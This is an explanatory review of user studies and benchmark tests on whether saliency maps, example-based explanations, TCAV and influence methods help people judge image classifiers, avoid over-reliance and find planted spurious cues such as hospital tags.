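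The effect of the boxes is easier to interpret, because hiding them left the rest of the explanation unchanged. The boxes significantly raised accuracy on birds, by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr, but made no significant difference on ImageNet. Most people can compare everyday objects such as toasters without help, but they may not know which part of a sparrow to look at. The gain on birds is the best evidence so far for combining heatmaps with examples, because the boxes show which parts of the examples matter, as a heatmap would.

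Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also let the classifier decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. On birds, the team with CHM-Corr reached 86.25% accuracy, below the 87.38% that ResNet-50 reached alone, even though CHM-Corr had helped users.

### The wider evidence

Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 that included a condition without explanations, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% some harm and 70.2% at least one null effect, and many found more than one of these. Benefits mostly appeared where the classifier was right when people had to judge the image, and where it was wrong when they had to judge or predict the classifier. The dog experiment fits the first pattern and the experiment by Folke and colleagues fits the second. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect, so a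 sharper map alone probably would not change the results much. However, only about half of the studies reported statistical tests.

None of the experiments above tested a pixel-gradient map against examples. The more recent user studies by Kares and colleagues (2025) and Bhusal and colleagues (2026) included pixel-gradient maps but no examples. Müller counted SmoothGrad in 20.6% of the studies and Integrated Gradients in 14.7%, so researchers have often tested such maps on people. Adding a group shown nearest neighbours would not be difficult.

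Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach the comparison by calculation. They ask how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the explanation alone than with no information about the case:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid z]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, s)]$$

Here $z$ is the explanation, $a$ the decision, $s$ the true state and $u$ the value of the outcome. In their medical example, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing a biopsy is worth 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Without further information, the best choice is to do no biopsies, which gives an average value of 0.5. If an explanation separates the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%, doing biopsies only in the first group raises the average value to 0.6, so the explanation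 is worth 0.1.

On a set of chest X-rays, nearest examples scored higher on this measure than LIME or SHAP. But the score is an upper limit on how much an explanation could help someone who knows exactly how it relates to the disease, and no real user does. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Explanations can only help people who miss something in the image, so an explanation that helps one user may be useless to another. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

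### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong label because the system seems convincing. Overall accuracy can hide it, as the dog experiment shows, so it helps to look at how often people accept correct and wrong labels separately. An explanation that makes people accept more of both has made them more trusting, while one that widens the gap between the two has helped them tell right from wrong. These are the rates for ordinary photographs in the two accept-or-reject studies:

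| | Accepted correct labels | Accepted wrong labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence only | 85.62% | 39.20% | 46.42 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 40.62% | 48.52 |
| ImageNet, 3-NN | 89.28% | 36.67% | 52.61 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.14% | 58.29% | 16.85 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.85% | 60.53% | 17.32 |
| Dogs, 3-NN | 79.56% | 66.99% | 12.57 |
| Birds, no explanation | 89.87% | 58.78% | 31.09 |
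| Birds, kNN | about 96% | 66.78% | about 30 |
| Birds, CHM-Corr with boxes | 85.99% | 46.55% | 39.44 |

Showing nearest neighbours made people accept wrong labels about eight or nine points more often, for both dogs and birds. The kNN classifier had actually used those images to choose the label, so a more faithful display did not prevent over-reliance. In the 2021 study, Grad-CAM raised acceptance slightly on both datasets but had little effect on the gap.

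CHM-Corr's boxes had the opposite effect, making users more suspicious of both correct and wrong labels. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that users lost confidence when a box marked a patch of background. The CHM-Corr images were also more varied than the kNN images, which gave users more chances to see a difference.

Over-reliance lowers people's accuracy less when the classifier is wrong less often. Half the labels in the bird experiment were wrong, but the classifier mislabels only about one in seven images in the full bird test set. If people behaved the same way there, kNN users would be right about 87% of the time, users without an explanation about 83%, and CHM-Corr users about 81%. kNN, which led people to accept the most wrong labels, would then give the highest accuracy, as 3-NN did on natural dogs. But CHM-Corr users would still catch 53 of every 100 wrong labels and kNN users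 only 33, which could well justify the lower overall accuracy if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

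## Which explanation reveals a faulty classifier

A classifier can label most images correctly and still have a serious fault. If a hospital's tag appears on most of the training X-rays that show arthritis, a network may learn to recognise the tag, and it will then fail at a hospital that uses different tags. A developer who doesn't suspect the fault needs an explanation that exposes it before anyone uses the network on patients.

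To test whether explanations can reveal a faulty classifier, researchers plant a fault. They alter the training images so that a chosen cue appears with one label, train a network, confirm that it relies on the cue, and check whether the explanations reveal that reliance. Because the researchers know roughly what a correct map should highlight, this design avoids a basic problem of faithfulness tests.

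*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives an early example. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, then showed people some of its predictions. More than a third trusted the classifier, and a little under half mentioned snow as a possible cue. Trust fell substantially after people saw LIME's explanations, but the explanations may have partly confirmed what those who mentioned snow already suspected.

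### Faults in the data, the network and the input

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by where they arise. The training data may contain spurious cues or wrong labels, a bug may reset some of the network's trained weights, or the network may receive images unlike those it was trained on. The researchers tested 15 methods that highlight parts of the input, including most of the pixel-gradient ones.

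Researchers planted a spurious cue by placing photographs of birds on a background of sky and photographs of dogs on a background of bamboo forest. The trained network had learned the backgrounds, because it also sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy.

They then used SSIM to compare each map with two masks. The first is evenly bright over the background and black over the animal. The second weights the first by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. These are the averages over 190 images for some of the methods:

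| | Even mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the background. SmoothGrad was no better at this than the plain gradient. VarGrad came close to last with the mask that had an evenly bright background and first with the mask that was nearly black, probably because taking the variance leaves most of a map nearly black too.

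The maps were of little use for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels, then compared a mislabelled image's map with the map of the same image from a network that had learned the right label. The two maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the map would not alert a developer to the wrong label.

An image unlike the training data was also hard to detect by looking at its saliency map. When a network trained on handwritten digits received a picture of clothing, its plain gradient map looked fairly similar to the map from a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.70. But the two maps ranked the pixels quite differently, with a rank correlation of almost zero. In the test with reset weights, guided backpropagation and related methods failed much as they had in the randomisation checks.

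### What the testers relied on

The same researchers asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the network's labels and saliency maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, then rated whether the network was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

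People firmly rejected a network trained on random labels and one with random weights in its last layer because the predicted labels were wrong. They rarely mentioned the maps. They also rejected a network that had to label breeds it had never seen, again because of its predicted labels.

Another network had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its labels were probably mostly right and the maps were the main evidence of a fault. These are the mean ratings:

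| | Normal network | Network that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, people were clearly less willing to sell the faulty network than the normal one. Most said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, though some recommended the network anyway. The gap in ratings between the two networks was slightly larger with SmoothGrad, but its ratings did not differ significantly from the plain gradient's for either network. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one.

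The study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the networks from the labels alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may rely less on the labels in a subject they know nothing about.

### Known and unknown cues

In that experiment, the cue was visible in every test photograph. A developer checking an X-ray network might look only at images without a hospital tag, or see the tags without suspecting them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their tests around this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

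To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class:

$$\Pr\left[\hat{y}(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \;\middle|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the image $x$ with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that goes with the cue. If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes 180 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

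They measured how useful the maps were by comparing pairs of them with SSIM:

- **Detection of a known cue** compares the faulty network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the two networks' maps of an image without the tag. A high value is bad, because the faulty network's map then looks normal.
- **False alarm** compares the normal network's map of a tagged image with the ideal map. A high value is bad, because the map blames a tag that the network ignores. A second version compares it with the faulty network's map instead.

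The results for the tag look encouraging until one puts detection and false alarms side by side:

| Similarity to the ideal map | Plain gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, faulty network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, faulty network | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal network | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
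| Dogs, faulty network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

A developer needs a large difference between the faulty and the normal network, and the largest in the table is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands. On dogs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more for the normal network than for the faulty one. Guided backpropagation had the best detection scores throughout, but also the most false alarms. A printed tag has sharp edges, so a method that mostly copies edges will mark it whether or not the network uses it.

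SSIM may also overrate the guided maps. Here a good map has to match a clean ideal, so speckle lowers the score even if the map puts plenty of weight on the tag. In the randomisation checks, where a good map was supposed to change, SSIM favoured noisy maps instead.

Detection scores for the blurred background ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail on this cue even when the developer knows about it. That seems plausible, since blur affects the whole background and a map can only show which areas matter, not that blur is the problem. However, a table in their appendix lists scores from 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays on what appears to be the same measure, so this result is less certain than the one for tags.

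When the tag was missing from the image, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers take this as evidence that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. The lower figures are hard to interpret, because by the researchers' rule of thumb they mean the maps looked rather different. It would help to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ when the networks are trained from different random starts. But a developer usually has only one network and so has no normal map to compare with, and a map of an untagged hand cannot highlight a tag.

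### Concepts and influential training images

The same study tested a concept method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on something the user specifies. To test for hospital tags, the user collects images with tags and trains a simple linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. This gives a direction $v$ in feature space, and the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations $h$ shows how the score changes in that direction:

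$$\nabla_h S_c \cdot v$$

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. However, TCAV tests only the concepts that a user chooses, so it can miss a fault that the user doesn't suspect. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the faulty network's results did not differ significantly from the normal one's.

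For example-based explanations, the researchers ranked training images by influence functions. They computed these on a linear model trained to imitate the network, because influence estimates are unreliable for deep networks. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty network's top-ranked images included more tagged ones. A developer could therefore find the fault by starting with a tagged image and noticing what the top-ranked images had in common.

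A developer who did not notice the tags might be reassured, because in the faulty networks more of the top-ranked images belonged to the same class as the input, as one would hope to see from a network that had learned the subject properly. If every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, the most influential images for a tagged pre-puberty hand are other pre-puberty hands, so the fault itself makes the display look sensible.

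Influence functions seem better suited to finding wrong labels. In a 2020 trial, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by each one's influence on its own loss. On average, they had to check 11% of the training set to reach a given mislabelled image, compared with about 50% in random order. They used only 50 examples and called for much more testing.

### The study with 200 people

The 2022 paper also provides a comparison that the accept-or-reject experiments lack, between a pixel-gradient map and training images. Its 200 participants rated dog-breed networks on the same scale from 1 to 5, with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV, influential training images or labels alone. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

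| | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV users clearly rejected the faulty network, and only when they were warned. SmoothGrad users rated the faulty network a point below the normal one, while users who saw training images gave both a 3. The training images may have made people more cautious about every network without helping them find the faulty one.

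That gives SmoothGrad a slight advantage over examples. But medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, and the study did not include nearest neighbours or Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as practitioners, although only 51 of the 200 reported being machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field.

One way to make unknown cues easier to find is to combine saliency maps from many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful regions and tabulates how much importance the maps give to each kind of region across the images. It reports detecting shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images. The developer would not have to pick the right image, but some of the images must still contain the cue, and false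 alarms in the maps could carry over into the table. Alqaraawi and colleagues likewise recommended looking beyond explanations of single images.

### Choosing the better of two networks

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, introduced a different fault. They trained one network to detect buses and trains, and another on a set where the images labelled as buses and trains showed cars, vans and trucks. People with some machine-learning experience studied 32 example images with both networks' predictions, then answered 15 questions about which network to use, 12 of them about particular photographs. In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a single network's answer.

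Some participants saw maps only with the 32 examples, and others also saw them with the questions. The researchers included an "oracle" map, drawn by simple rules to reveal the right answer or, in the blurring task, strongly suggest it.

| | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
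| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant. With 42 people in seven groups, each group had only about six, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The SmoothGrad result in the second row differs from the one below it by 31 points, and the lower result only just missed the threshold for significant harm (p = 0.010, with a limit of 0.0083). Seeing the maps during the questions may have distracted people from what they had learned. Those who saw maps only with the examples often said they compared each new photograph with similar ones, while those who had maps throughout rarely did.

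Im and colleagues report that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but only the oracle maps did so. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps and one of the six without maps. In the blurring task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, compared with three of the 24 who had real maps.

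### Drawing the map on the training images

A saliency map of a test image cannot highlight a cue that is not in the image, and an influential training image may contain the cue without anyone noticing it. Bacha and George, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine the two by drawing the map on the training image. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient cosine between the test image and every training image.
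2. Select the training images that most helped or harmed the prediction.
3. For each one, compute how the gradient cosine would change if its pixels changed slightly.

In symbols,

$$C = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\right), \qquad \text{map} = \nabla_{x_{\text{train}}} C$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $z$ is an image with its label, and $x_{\text{train}}$ is the pixels of the training image. The first formula uses gradients with respect to the weights, and the second differentiates the result with respect to pixels. The map is therefore a plain gradient map of a different score, and just as noisy, so the researchers smooth it with SmoothGrad.

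The same training image can have different maps for different test images. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when the test image showed a dog. In another case, the network mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the most harmful training images contained both animals, and the map highlighted the dog.

Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep as a spurious cue. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mostly the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their maps highlighted the square. A developer could start from an ordinary mistake like this without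 knowing that the cue existed, which is the situation in which the 2022 tests found saliency maps uninformative.

It is less clear how much the map contributed. Any training picture of a sheep would have had a red square, and a person shown several of these pictures would hardly need a map to notice it. The map should be more useful for an inconspicuous cue, such as a small tag on a cluttered X-ray. It would probably not help much with a blurred background, for the same reason that other maps don't.

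The researchers also varied how common the cue was. They trained networks on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, with a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dogs, and then added the patch to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the networks mislabelled more of these ships, and more of the brightest pixels in the training images' maps fell inside the patch. Some of the rise in bright pixels is automatic, because when more dogs have a patch, more of the selected images have one to highlight. The test also used only five ships for each setting, and all of them had the patch, so the single sheep is the only evidence about cues that are missing from the test image.

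A third test checked whether the highlighted pixels matter in training. The researchers kept only the top-ranked pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on it for one more step. With 20% of the pixels kept, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The difference was significant for every share up to 60%. This result supports the maps, although connected patches may have an unfair advantage over scattered pixels, as in the removal-and-retraining tests.

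The researchers knew about the red square when they read the map. They ran no user study, and an illustrative case cannot show how often a developer without that knowledge would find the fault. They also didn't test for false alarms, which would require a second network trained with red squares on sheep and cows alike, so that the square is useless as a cue. If the maps highlighted the square for that network too, they would be weak evidence that the first network relied on it.
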